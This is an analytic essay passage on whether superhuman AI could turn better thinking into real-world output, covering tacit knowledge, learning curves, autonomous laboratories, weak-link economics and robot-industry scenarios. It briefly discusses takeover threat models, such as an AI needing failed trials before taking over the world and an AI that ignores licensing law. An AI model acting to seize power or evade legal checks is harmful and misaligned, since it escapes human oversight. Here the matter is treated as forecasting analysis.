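Luna made some mistakes that a person with ordinary experience of shops would probably have avoided. It charged \$48 for a book that normally sells for \$25, and it let 27 late arrivals by staff pass without a warning. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. It is unclear how much of the loss was Luna's fault, because many new shops lose money in their first few months and nobody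 gave a human manager the same premises and budget.

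## Knowledge that comes only from experiment and practice

A shop manager learns much of the job by running a shop, and an engine maker learns much of its trade from engines that failed. If thought alone cannot supply this knowledge, a superhuman AI would have to gather it as people do, at the pace of work in the factory or laboratory.

*Limits to Learning*, an essay sceptical of superintelligence, defends a strong form of this view, arguing that people owe their abilities to a culture that has accumulated solutions by trial and error. Hardly anyone, it argues, could have invented even counting on their own. Romans used clumsy numerals for centuries, though they were no less intelligent than the children who now learn better ones at school. The essay argues that an AI attempting something unprecedented, such as taking over the world, would also have to fail first, and that people would notice.

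The essay finds support in scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's error from its size and its training data. A common form is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model, $D$ is the amount of data, and $E$ is the irreducible error. Researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. An infinitely large model would remove the second term but leave the third, so more thinking power eventually stops helping without more data.

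However, the constants in the formula describe one kind of learner. A child becomes fluent after hearing fewer than a hundred million words, while large language models train on trillions, so learning can evidently be much more efficient. We therefore can't use the formula to work out how little data a better learner would need.

### Tricks that nobody wrote down

Some of a company's knowledge is tacit, meaning skill that people use but have not written down and often cannot put into words. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. No laboratory had succeeded using written instructions alone, and all the successful ones had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

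Noah Smith gives the example of Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, he writes, its highest bump would be a millimetre. Smith thinks nobody knows how Zeiss does it, even at Zeiss, because the method consists of a vast number of small tricks and each employee knows different ones. He argues that if anyone could write the method down, Chinese companies would already have stolen it, or paid former employees to explain it.

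A superhuman AI could not learn these tricks by reading, but Smith expects AI to make tacit knowledge a much smaller obstacle. A company could give its workers glasses and gloves that record everything they do, and put sensors throughout the plant. AI would combine the records and suggest many small changes. The company would keep those that worked and repeat the process. Smith imagines firms improving their processes five times faster than they do today. The AI would need to handle a lot of data quickly, but it would not have to be more intelligent than a person.

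No factory example supports this proposal yet, and it is more convincing for some tricks than for others. By comparing hundreds of shifts, an AI might notice a habit that even the best polisher was unaware of, but it could not record tricks known only to another company's workers. Smith also hopes that American refiners of rare earths could catch up with Chinese ones, who have had four decades of practice. Sensors in an American plant would record only American methods, so the AI would have to find the missing tricks by experiment, and each trial would take as long as the chemical process itself.

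In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect tacit knowledge to slow AI down, because AI may have to learn separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation, if firms don't want to share sensitive data. Such secrecy would protect Zeiss from its competitors but not from an AI that worked for Zeiss. Recording the tricks would also make them easier to steal, since a file is much easier to copy than the habits of a thousand employees.

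### The learning curve

In many industries, unit costs fall by a regular percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Economists call this pattern a learning curve, or Wright's law, after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, who described it in 1936. If the first unit costs $C_1$ and each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction $d$, the cost after $x$ units is

$$C(x) = C_1\,x^{\log_2(1-d)}$$

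If costs fall 20% with each doubling, they halve after about three doublings. In estimates Forethought collected for its research note *The Industrial Explosion*, halving costs takes one to 2.5 doublings in hardware industries and one to ten in chemicals.

One reader of that note expected superintelligence to make the curve steeper, because it would learn faster and need fewer experiments. An author replied that a superintelligence might instead learn, say, ten times as much from each unit, which would reduce costs once and leave the slope unchanged.

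The table compares the two views for a factory that has already produced some goods when the AI takes over. People's costs are assumed to fall by 20% per doubling. In the steeper version, the AI's costs fall by 36% per doubling, as much as people's costs fall in two doublings. Each figure is a percentage of the cost at the takeover.

| Doublings of output since the takeover | People | AI that learns ten times as much per unit | AI with a steeper curve |
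|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 46 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 33 | 41 |
| 3 | 51 | 25 | 26 |
| 10 | 11 | 5 | 1 |

The AI that learns ten times as much soon has costs about half as high as people's would be, and the ratio then stays almost constant. The AI with the steeper curve keeps pulling ahead of people, and after ten doublings of output its costs are about 1% of the starting level, compared with 11% for people. But it has no advantage over the first AI until output has grown more than eightfold, so in an industry whose output doubles every ten years, the two views would lead to similar predictions for decades.

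The author objected to the steeper curve mainly because it implied an ever-growing advantage. After ten doublings, the AI would have reached a cost that people would reach only after twenty, so it would have learned about a thousand times as much per unit as people did. The author saw no reason for a ratio that began at ten to grow like that.

The reader answered that people can stop improving. Ten-year-olds might never build a good robot, however many they made. Modern engineers can also design a rope bridge that holds on the first attempt, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. The author accepted that the ratio could become extreme if people reached a plateau and the AI did not, and also suggested that a superintelligence might discover an advance in learning as large as the scientific method was, and learn 10,000 times as much from each unit. By the same formula,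 a single gain of that size would cut costs by about 95%. So the size of a one-time gain may matter more than whether the slope changes.

Nobody has measured either number for a superhuman AI. The nearest evidence comes from self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and Kuo, 2025) found that the reference strategies used for comparison needed a median of six times as many experiments as these laboratories to reach the same goal. The gap tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust. If a factory with the 20% curve learned six times as much per unit, its costs would eventually be about 44% lower. However, the reference strategy can be as simple as choosing experiments at random, and skilled engineers do better than that.

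Learning curves may also overstate how much manufacturers learn from production. Costs fall partly because factories get larger and suppliers improve, and an AI that learned more from each engine would not add to those savings.

### How much practice driving takes

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is difficult. They add that societies will not, and should not, allow experiments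 on people, such as drug trials or tests of economic policy, to expand rapidly.

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that teenagers can learn to drive by practising now and then for a few months, and that some drive acceptably after only 10 to 20 hours. Any universal limit on the speed of learning must therefore be high enough to allow this. They think self-driving cars took longer because current AI is less data-efficient, meaning that it learns less from the same experience. They see no reason why that should remain true, or, as with forecasting, why the human level should be the maximum.

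A teenager learning to drive starts with an advantage, after some sixteen years of watching things move and avoiding collisions on foot. That advantage is itself experience, and an AI could also bring general experience to a new task, from video or other machines. Its developers would have to collect that experience only once for all its copies.

The reply is weaker on safety, because learning to drive well and showing that a car drives well are different tasks. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as American drivers. Those drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance is

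$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

A car that had mastered driving in ten hours would need just as many miles to prove it this way. Regulators can get useful evidence sooner from minor crashes, which are far more common. People also let teenagers drive without that proof, partly because they have long experience of teenagers. An AI that nobody had to license could skip the proof, so the requirement restrains a company selling engines much more than an AI that ignores the law.

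### Simulation in place of experiment

Simulation is the obvious way around slow experiments, since a computer can run a million trials overnight. *Limits to Learning* points out that this works for Go and chess because people invented those games, so a simulated game is the same as a real one.

Engineering simulations rely on equations that people have tested against reality. They work well for stresses in a bracket or smooth airflow over a wing, where the equations are reliable and the material behaves as expected. They can reveal unnoticed consequences of their inputs, but they can't supply facts that the inputs leave out. In 2023 the parent company of Pratt & Whitney disclosed that microscopic contamination in metal powder could make some PW1100G engine discs crack early. A simulation that assumed clean metal would have missed this, however powerful the computer. A better engineer might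 have thought of contamination and simulated it, but would still have had to inspect real metal to learn how common it was.

In biology, scientists often lack even the equations. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) notes that computer predictions about proteins often fail to transfer to the laboratory. A small experiment can also mislead people about a larger one. In one project that used GPT-5 to improve a recipe for making protein, a mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells of a test plate, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture there.

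Calculation can still reduce the number of expensive tests. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) proposes an AI agent that predicts the result of a costly measurement from a cheap one, and pays for the costly one only when the prediction is too uncertain. Suppose a cheap measurement costs \$50 and a costly one \$1,000, and the prediction is certain enough four times out of five. The average cost per sample falls to \$250, so the same budget pays for four times as many samples. The gain depends on how well the agent can detect unreliable predictions, which is hardest for materials unlike any it has data on.

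### What autonomous laboratories have achieved

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes one of the largest tests of AI-directed experiments. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory to try to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins from the contents of broken-up cells. GPT-5 designed plates with 78 different mixtures, each in four copies. Software rejected any design the machines could not carry out, robots mixed and incubated the rest, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round.

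The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures (OpenAI's announcement gives more than 36,000) in six rounds over six months. The best one made a standard test protein for \$422 a gram, 40% below the \$698 that another research group had reported in 2025. The yield per litre also rose by 27%.

GPT-5 suggested several of the ingredients behind the other group's savings before it saw that group's paper. But it had important help from people, who adjusted solutions that the robots were dispensing badly, supplied improved DNA and cell extract, and gave it the paper and internet access before the third-to-last round. Costs and yields then improved sharply, so it is hard to say how much of the saving came from GPT-5's reasoning. Comparing GPT-5 with expert biologists using the same robots would be more informative than comparing it with another group's published result.

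A faster model alone probably could not have finished the work much sooner, but a better-equipped laboratory could have. Each mixture incubated for about 20 hours, so the six rounds needed only about five days of incubation. Most of the six months presumably went on preparing materials, running 480 plates and deciding what to change. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that it has shown the result for only one protein and one production system, and that the work still needed experienced operators.

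Some experiments are much quicker. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) describes PoLARIS, an American system that makes light-emitting nanomaterials in tiny droplets. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and used each result to adjust later recipes. Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University argues that algorithms now propose materials faster than laboratories can test them. More machines could close much of that gap where a test takes minutes, but they would help less where a test has to run for a year.

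*Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* (The Brighter Side of News) describes a system, built by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, that derived 1,933 hypotheses about yeast from some 60,000 recorded facts. Robots then tested a selection. The system correctly predicted that the amino acid arginine would strengthen caffeine's effect on the cells. It also predicted that lysine would make yeast more vulnerable to high concentrations of sugar, but lysine clearly protected the cells, the Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reported. Although yeast is one of the most thoroughly studied organisms in biology, the error came to light only when robots ran the experiment. GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, planned the experiments, so a model that reasons better might have made fewer such mistakes.

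Other results suggest that some language models learn little from experiments. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu had openly available models choose genetic and chemical experiments, then secretly shuffled the results. The models did just as well with shuffled results as with true ones, so they must have relied on what they already knew. Older statistical methods did better than the models. Newer reasoning models look more useful. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* combined them with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for choosing the next experiment from the results so far. The combination did better than the statistical method alone, especially early in the search, when there are few results to learn from and background knowledge should help most.

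AI is still weak at physical work. An AI system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory planned five test experiments for a laboratory robot, and the robot fully carried out two of them, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*.

Running an experiment doesn't guarantee the right conclusion. In 2023 the developers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, claimed that it had made dozens of new materials. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports that a correction in January 2026 revised the claims about the materials' novelty and the success of the syntheses. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that automated laboratories need more independent replication. A superhuman AI might interpret its measurements better than A-Lab's developers did, but it would still have to use some of its experiments to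 check its results.

### Enzymes and drugs

AI can sometimes produce large improvements from a small number of experiments. In 2025 Huimin Zhao and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that an automated system had improved two enzymes in four rounds over four weeks. One became 26 times as active at neutral pH, and the other became 16 times as active in one of its reactions. The team made and tested fewer than 500 variants of each. Even a chain of twenty amino acids has about $10^{26}$ possible sequences, and enzymes are far longer, so nobody could have found these variants by testing every sequence. The approach suited this task because the measurements were quick and had a clear numerical target.

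Drugs are harder, because the final test is in patients. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in Phase I trials, which mainly test safety. That is considerably higher than the usual rate. In Phase II trials, which test whether a drug works, four of ten had succeeded, which is about the usual rate. With so few drugs, these results are only suggestive, but they are what we would expect if AI were good at designing safe molecules and no better than people at knowing which biological process to target.

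In 2025 Insilico Medicine published encouraging trial results for rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease. AI helped find both the drug and its target. Among 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The trial was too small to establish that the drug works, and a larger one will take years. A more intelligent designer could avoid many failed trials by raising the chance that a drug succeeds, but could do little to shorten the successful trial.

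### A trial with laboratory novices

AI could also pass on practical skills to people who lack them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. The five tasks included measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

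Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

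So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed, so they overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them.

The evidence is mixed on whether written advice can convey practical skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with one's hands. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, although biologists usually learn this skill from a mentor. The AI models were least helpful in assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. A better model could avoid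 these errors of knowledge and reasoning without doing any lab work.

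## From better thinking to more output: bottlenecks in the economy

The fourth premise is that a cognitive advantage leads to practical results. For a single product, the main obstacles were slow tests, suppliers and experiments. A whole economy also needs land, energy, machines and people who want what it makes. Economists and AI researchers have estimated how much more an economy would produce if thinking became cheap and very good. Their estimates range from output a few percent higher in 2040 to a stock of robots that eventually doubles every few weeks.

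### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. The idea comes from economics, where the marginal return to labour or land is the extra output from one more unit when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots.

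Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would limit them: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, already have many theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

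Amodei therefore rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days. He finds it equally implausible that the AI would add very little, because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people could solve much faster. His company sells AI, so he has an interest in the returns to intelligence being high, but people who expect low returns can use the same framework.

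### Weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. The economist Michael Kremer later applied the same principle to a model of production, in which excellent work on most parts of a job cannot make up for failure on one. Economists call the limiting parts weak links.

A simple production function shows how much depends on them. Suppose that output $Y$ comes from thinking $T$ and physical inputs $P$, which carry equal weight:

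$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,T^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical inputs, firms increase the ratio of thinking to physical inputs by about $\sigma$ percent. The formula becomes $2/(1/T+1/P)$ when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\sqrt{TP}$ when $\sigma$ is 1. The table keeps physical inputs at 1 and increases only thinking.

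| Thinking | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 | Output if the elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 31.6 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking only doubles output, and a tenfold increase in thinking achieves most of that gain. With an elasticity of 1, a thousandfold increase in thinking multiplies output by about 32, and output has no ceiling.

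Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask a similar question about the American economy. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share $s$ of all costs, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2% of the economy. Jones and Tonetti estimate very roughly that work anyone could do remotely on a computer makes up a third. They also consider a distant future in which machines do 95% of everything.

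| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Output at $\sigma=0.3$ | Output at $\sigma=0.5$ | Output at $\sigma=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive labour (one third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, so they conclude that perfect automation of all cognitive labour would by itself raise output by less than a fifth.

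History gives this view some support. Income per person in the United States has grown by a steady 2% or so a year for 150 years, even as electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet spread. Charles Jones, in an article summarised by Conversable Economist (2026), writes that an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. But growth might have slowed without these inventions, so the steady rate doesn't show that they achieved little. They also couldn't do most kinds of thinking, as a superhuman AI could.

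### What is known about the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti base their figure of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms substitute capital, such as machines and buildings, for labour. A review of many such studies found a mean estimate of 0.3, while one recent paper found 0.4 to 0.5 and another found 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because a firm that can hand more tasks to machines has another way to replace workers.

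They also look at the share of business income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has increased enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share of their money on computers as they got cheaper.

For research, Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Its result for the median field corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5. The study examined what happened when the people on a team varied, so it is only indirect evidence about better machines.

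None of this work measures how easily thinking can replace physical inputs. An engineer can save titanium by designing thinner parts, but the engine still has to be made of something. The elasticity of substitution is therefore probably somewhere between none and perfect. It may also depend on the time span, since a factory has to use the machines it owns over a year but can replace them over a decade.

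The estimates are also hard to apply to a superhuman AI because they come from fairly small changes. In the first table, doubling the amount of thinking gives an output of 1.33 at one elasticity and 1.41 at the other, a 6% difference that an economist could easily miss in real data. With a thousandfold increase, the two outputs differ by a factor of about 16. The elasticity may also change over such a range, since firms might discover ways of using cheap thought that nobody had reason to look for when it was expensive, or run out of uses for it.

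### When AI works on the bottlenecks

Amodei's main reply is that AI would use its intelligence to get around the other limits over time. It might develop cell tests to replace animal experiments, or help reform the rules for clinical trials. He expects the limits to be severe at first and then to weaken, though some, such as the laws of physics, would remain.

His best example is biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of bacteria's immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. That delay looks like a shortage of insight, but missed opportunities are much easier to recognise afterwards, and a list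 of successful discoveries leaves out the many promising ideas that experiments ruled out.

The weak-link formula also doesn't account for people changing jobs. Suppose that cognitive labour, physical labour, and machines and buildings each account for a third of the economy. If AI took over all the cognitive labour and the displaced office workers doubled the physical workforce, output would rise by about 48% at an elasticity of 0.3, compared with 19% if nobody moved. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* quotes Amodei making a similar point in May 2026, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. By Amdahl's law, a worker who spent all day on that tenth could do ten times as much, if customers wanted that much.

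Benjamin Jones finds that, in research, the range of tasks an AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He assumes that machines and materials account for a third of research spending and that the elasticity is 0.5. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do but took on no new ones, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, progress would be up to 4 times as fast. The limit would be 9 times if they took over half of those tasks, and 225 times if they took over 90%.

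By this calculation, an AI would have to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks before progress could be ten times as fast, however clever the AI was. It could probably do that in mathematics or software, where nearly all the work is thinking, but drug development and particle physics also require many physical experiments. Jones adds that an economy combines the results of many research fields, so the slowest fields could also hold back growth. He still thinks a modest acceleration would matter a great deal. If productivity grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

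### How weak links could delay faster growth

Jones and Tonetti agree that automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. They estimate that the productivity of American businesses would have grown 87% less since 1950 if no more tasks had been automated. So most of the growth came from automating new tasks, which a general AI would presumably do too.

Their model of the future has two main versions. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040, and becomes explosive before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

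These numbers deserve caution. Jones and Tonetti measured how many tasks machines had taken over in the past by asking ChatGPT, a method they call "heroic". The faster version also starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice America's usual rate. In both versions, many tasks still require people for decades, so anyone who expects AI and robots to take over those tasks by 2035 will reject the forecast even if they accept the theory of weak links.

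Bayesian Investor (2026) disagrees for roughly this reason. In the fastest scenario the blog discusses, which comes from a version of the same paper, growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will happen earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, instead cites the paper's slower scenario, in which output is only 4% higher by 2040. He argues that economists and AI researchers disagree largely about whether weak links are a serious constraint. Similarly, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

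Weak links limit the growth AI can produce more than they limit the harm it can do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can have severe effects. An industry's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance in a conflict. An AI that was superhuman only at software, for example, might add 1% to national output yet be able to help someone break into the financial system.

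### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought describes how AI might remove the physical bottleneck through a feedback loop in which robots build factories that build more robots. Forethought expects this loop to start later than rapid progress in AI and to go more slowly at first. A company can copy a new AI model millions of times almost immediately, but it would need years to manufacture millions of robots.

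Forethought's roughly tenfold gain in physical output comes from the first stage, in which AI directs human workers who wear sensors. Forethought thinks this stage could happen quickly because it requires no new machines. But the gain would come only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Many workers might also refuse to wear the sensors.

The second stage begins when robots can do all physical work, including making more robots. Machines of many shapes would reproduce collectively, through a network of mines, mills and factories, rather than each robot copying itself. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how fast the stock could double with today's physical technology and unlimited AI thinking.

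One way to estimate how fast industry could grow is to compare the value factories add with the capital they use. In 2022 American manufacturing added value worth roughly half of its physical capital, so if all of that value took the form of new capital, the capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less. But much of American manufacturing makes food, fuel and medicine, in plants that cannot make machine tools. Factories would also need more steel and electricity, so the industries that supply them would have to grow too.

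The other method asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. Forethought starts with a manual worker's annual pay of about \$40,000. It triples this because a robot can work day and night, and doubles it because the AI would direct the robot as skilfully as the best workers. A robot that costs \$100,000 would then pay for itself in this many months:

$$12\times\frac{100{,}000}{40{,}000\times 3\times 2}=5$$

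Building new factories, instead of renting space in old ones, raises the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human thinking brings it back to about one year. The calculation's main weakness is that it uses today's wages. If there were hundreds of millions of robots, manual work would be much less scarce, and each robot would probably earn far less than \$240,000 a year.

Forethought's summary puts the first doubling at about a year, though its appendix ends with "a few years". The difference matters because of what comes next. Robots get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, as learning curves predict, and cheaper robots multiply faster. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after the number of robots has doubled between one and five times. If the first doubling takes $T$ years and the rate doubles after every $k$ doublings, the total time for all later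 growth is

$$kT\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\dots\right)=2kT$$

Growth would reach its physical limits within two to ten years if $T$ is one year, but could take as long as thirty if $T$ is three years. The formula puts no limit on growth, whereas Forethought expects robots to double no faster than every few days or weeks. It bases this limit on animals such as fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks.

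That speed applies to the third stage, nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble products. Small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones, as bacteria show. But bacteria make only more bacteria, and nobody has built an artificial machine that copies itself from raw materials and can also produce an engine. The third stage is therefore much more speculative than the second. Forethought also accepts that one type of equipment could slow all the rest if it failed to get cheaper.

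### War production as a precedent

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, expects the robot stage to begin faster than most economists would think possible. In the scenario, superintelligent systems convert car factories to make robots, much as American factories switched to weapons in the Second World War, but about five times as fast. The factories soon make a million robots a month.

There would be enough raw material to build the robots. Twelve million robots of 70 kilograms each would weigh about 840,000 tonnes, less than 1% of the weight of the cars and lorries the world makes in a year. The supply of precise gears, motors and hands is a more likely constraint, because car factories don't make them in the necessary form, and the companies that do would have to expand first.

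The war also shows how long a determined effort can take. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941 and did not reach a rate of one bomber an hour until 1944. Frequent design changes, faulty tooling and a shortage of workers and housing delayed production. A superhuman planner could have avoided many of the design and tooling mistakes, and robots don't need housing. But to do the job five times as fast, Ford would have had to finish in about seven months, including making and installing thousands of heavy tools. The first robot factories would also have to rely mostly on human builders.

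*AI 2027* assumes superintelligence, so its growth rates are not forecasts for a system that only reasons better than the best engineer. For such a system, a robot industry doubling time of several years seems easier to defend than one of several months. Even that growth would be extraordinary, since an industry that doubled every three years would be about ten times as large after a decade.

### How fast firms would adopt it

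Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that people and institutions limit how fast a technology spreads. They distinguish between inventing a capability, turning it into useful products, and getting organisations to change how they work. Electric motors took nearly forty years to transform factories because owners first had to redesign buildings arranged around a central steam engine. Adoption is delayed further in fields such as medicine, where regulators and insurers want evidence of safety.

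They also warn that counting users overstates adoption. They cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but this use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Both figures have probably risen in the two years since, but it is still useful to distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it.

The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters determine the pace of adoption. If a cautious bank takes ten years to approve an AI system, a rival that uses one immediately may take its customers. AI could also be easier to adopt than electricity was, since it can explain itself to staff and write the software that connects it to old systems.

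How soon the aggressive firms would dominate depends on how fast they can grow. Suppose AI-run firms begin with 1% of an industry's output and the other firms' output stays the same. If the AI-run firms double their output each year, they overtake the rest in under seven years. If they grow by 20% a year, they take about 25 years. A software company might manage the faster rate because it can serve new customers without building much. An engine maker would have to build plants, train suppliers and persuade airlines to buy an unfamiliar engine.

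Competition also works only where the law lets newcomers compete. An airline can't buy a cheaper engine that hasn't been certified, and a hospital can't replace its doctors with an unlicensed system. Governments could relax these rules, especially if they feared falling behind another country, and *AI 2027* imagines special zones with few regulations. So Narayanan and Kapoor seem more likely to be right about heavily regulated industries in peacetime, and the AI Futures Project about software, research laboratories and armed forces. AI companies adopt AI the most aggressively, and they need almost no one's permission to use it in their own research.

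### What AI has added to output so far

Software developers have adopted AI quickly, but much of the gain in coding has not led to more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only about 30%. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what users complain about. Releases are also only a rough measure of output, because a program that few people use adds little.

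Both elasticities from the first table can explain this result. If the two figures describe the same teams, an elasticity of 0.5 between coding and the other work implies that coding carries 36% of the weight in producing a release, and an elasticity of 1 implies about 25%. But the two elasticities imply very different gains from better AI. At 0.5, infinitely productive coding would raise releases by only 56%. At 1, a thousandfold increase in coding would make releases nearly six times as frequent, and further increases would keep adding more.

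Gains of this size are hard to see in national statistics. If software is 2% of the economy and its output rises by 30% over several years, total output will rise by at most about 0.6% over the same period. Ordinary ups and downs in the economy would hide most of that. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

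Economists also disagree about the near future. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. Even at the higher rate, AI would increase output by only about 7% over ten years.

Estimates and measurements like these describe AI that does some tasks while people do the rest. When coding speeds up but releases barely do, the bottleneck is mostly the people who review, test and make decisions. A superhuman AI could do much of that work too, so today's figures may greatly understate what it would achieve in software. The figures are better evidence of limits that better reasoning does not remove. For example, if users have time to try only so many new programs and an AI produces a thousand times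 as many, most of the extra programs will go unused.

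## Whether people with AI tools would keep up

If a superhuman AI started designing jet engines, the engineers at a rival firm would probably use AI too. The size of the capability gap therefore depends on whether the AI is competing with people working without AI or with people who direct AI tools (assisted humans).

### Power and intelligence

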